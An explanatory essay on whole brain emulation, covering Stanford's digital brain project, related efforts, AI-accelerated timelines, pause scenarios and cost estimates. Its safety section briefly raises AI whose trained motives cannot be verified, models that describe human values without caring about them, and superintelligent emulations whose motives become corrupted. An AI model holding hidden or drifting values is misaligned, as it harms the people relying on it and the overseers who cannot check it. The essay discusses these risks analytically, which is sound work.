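Several large projects use the phrase "digital brain" or "digital twin", but most are designed to predict what a brain will do. Stanford University announced one on 2 November 2026 that appears to be the best funded, though the university would not disclose the budget. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. The main donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai also contributed.

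In Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner will locate their brain activity to within about a millimetre, and wearable magnetic sensors will time it to the millisecond. An AI model will then learn to predict the recordings. The project will run ten such rounds, each adding another kind of mental activity.

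The team hopes that matching both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, will let the model infer activity in finer detail than either instrument can measure. The idea is testable, but it would not produce an emulation, because many different circuits could produce the same combined signal.

This matters little for the project's own aims. The project should help doctors detect and treat brain disorders (Chan 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*), and good predictions might be enough for that. The team plans to test the model on conditions it was not trained on, on other groups' data and against simpler models. An earlier Stanford project with a similar goal but a smaller scale produced an AI model that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images (Bai 2025, *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*).

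In a review described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues use "digital twin" more strictly, only for a model of one living person that is updated as new measurements arrive. They expect such models to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistical estimates and whole-brain scans. These models would be useful in medicine, but most of their synapses would still be guesses.

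Other groups are closer to emulation. The Open Brain Institute offers scientists tools for making detailed biological models. It builds on the Swiss Blue Brain Project, according to Mindplex's *Open Brain Institute launches digital brain research program* (2025). Google and Janelia supply wiring maps, and Leong (2026) says in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that Google is considering mapping fish and mice next. Eon Systems is the clearest case of a company that wants to emulate a human. Its website, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, presents emulation as a way for people to keep up with advanced AI, not as a way to reach superintelligence first.

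### Could AI finish the job quickly?

If AI systems learned to do most scientific work, they could also work on emulation. They could trace neurons, design microscopes, choose better experiments and write the modelling software. A project that would have taken people decades might then take a year or two. It would be hard to make it much shorter, because several steps depend on chemistry and living cells:

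1. **Learning rules.** If researchers look for these rules in neurons grown in dishes, the cells need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. At $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million, but nobody knows whether a million would be enough.
2. **A trial on a mouse.** Because scanning destroys the brain, the team would want at least one working mouse emulation before trying a human, and would have to watch it for long enough to check that it learned normally.
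3. **The human scan.** Preserving, expanding and staining the tissue would take several weeks with any number of machines. The imaging itself could go faster with more microscopes, but halving the time would mean doubling the number.

These steps mostly have to happen in order. Six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment, but it would probably take more than a year. Schons is also sceptical that AI will greatly speed up the whole process. He expects extraordinary gains in some places, but points out that dozens of steps depend on earlier ones and that much of the work requires practical skill with tissue.

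By then, emulations would probably have little economic use. AI that could finish the research this quickly would already be doing the kind of work people wanted emulations for, and it would keep improving. The 40,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 2,500 to 5,000 copies of an AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy. Metaculus forecasters gave a median cost of $7,620 for an hour of the first human emulation's own time, with a range of $138 to $381,000.

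Engineers might reduce the computing power needed to run emulations by distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Copying a person's responses over a few seconds might be fairly easy, but copying how their beliefs would change over several years could require running the full emulation for years to produce the training examples. The smaller network would also copy only the original's behaviour, so people who trusted emulations because of their internal workings would not have that reason to trust it.

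### Would emulation be a safer route?

The strongest reason to want emulations anyway is that they would start with human values. The builders of a new AI have to instil good motives through training, and may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded. An accurate copy of a kind and sensible person would already have that person's motives. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that emulations might help people build safe AI. She did not think a world with emulations would stay stable, so the emulations would have to solve the safety problem in whatever time they had.

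This argument holds only if the copy is very accurate. An emulation with slightly wrong brain chemistry could talk like the original on the first day but develop different values over the following months. Making it superintelligent would be a much bigger change, and Bostrom describes the risk that this would corrupt its motives.

Even a perfect copy might not be trustworthy. Someone who had behaved well all their life would wake up as software, perhaps with thousands of copies and great power, and nobody knows how people behave in that position. Researchers could read every connection in the emulation, but they would not know what most of them meant. They have the same difficulty with artificial networks, but they can at least design and retrain those to be easier to inspect.

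Emulations can help align AI with human values only if they are ready in time. Schons began studying emulation partly in the hope of achieving this alignment, but says he is now less certain about this because AI is developing so fast. Some people also think emulations are unnecessary for alignment because AI models trained on huge amounts of human writing already contain a lot of information about human values. This objection is weaker because a model can describe what people value without caring about it, while a copied person is supposed to care.

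### What if AI development stopped?

A long enough pause in AI development would let emulation arrive first. How long the pause would have to last depends on when it began. If governments stopped AI before it could do most scientific research, people would have to develop emulation themselves, and forecasts for that range from the 2040s to the next century. If governments stopped it later, people could use the existing AI systems and might need only a year or two, but they would have to trust those systems with the work.

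In the second case, money spent on emulation today could help only by bringing the finish date forward. A simple model shows how much that is worth. Suppose the pause has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulation would take *T* months, and earlier spending saves *d* of them. The spending matters only if the pause would have collapsed during those *d* months. The probability of this is

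e^(−*h*(*T* − *d*)) − e^(−*h**T*) ≈ *h* × *d* × e^(−*h**T*).

The probability that the spending determines whether the emulation is finished before the pause ends is highest when the pause lasts, on average, about as long as the emulation takes to build. If building it takes 12 months and the spending saves one month, the probability is about 3%. A very stable pause would last long enough without the spending, and a very fragile one would collapse too early even with it. The 3% also has to be multiplied by the chance that governments agree to such a pause at all.

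A pause in AI development would be hard to enforce alongside an emulation project, since one human emulation needs a data centre large enough to run thousands of AI models. Inspectors would have to check that the data centre ran only the emulation. The case for emulation as a safer route therefore depends on unusually good international cooperation, and governments that could cooperate that well might prefer to use the pause to make ordinary AI safe.

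### Would brain research speed up AI first?

Emulation research might also help AI more than it helps emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished human emulation would be very valuable, and might improve its own intelligence and prevent a disaster caused by AI. But it argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad. Engineers could apply a discovery about how the cortex learns to artificial networks long before anyone could copy a whole brain. A research programme is also much more likely to stop partway than to finish.

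Supporters of emulation present the same possibility as a benefit. The Allen Institute says the work may lead to AI that learns more efficiently, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it could be used to reverse-engineer evolution's solutions to hard computational problems.

The usual reply is that neuroscience now contributes very little to AI. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and the networks long used for recognising images borrowed from studies of vision. But most later advances, including the transformer design behind current language models, came from engineering and mathematics. Suppose neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and a $100 million emulation project adds a fifth to one year's funding for basic neuroscience. The project would then bring advanced AI forward by about

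0.03 × 0.2 × 365 ≈ 2 days.

A rare breakthrough could matter more than this average suggests. If there were a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saved AI developers five years, neuroscience would contribute an average of one year of AI progress per decade, or 10%. Even then, the same project would make AI arrive only about a week sooner.

The calculation is reasonable for today's small projects but works poorly for a large, successful one, because it assumes that emulation research is no more useful to AI than other neuroscience. A mouse emulation that learned like a living mouse would contain a working version of the brain's learning rules, which engineers could study and change. But such an emulation would cost around $1 billion and is unlikely before the 2030s, even on Schons's dates. If AI reaches human level before then, the discovery will come too late to make much difference.
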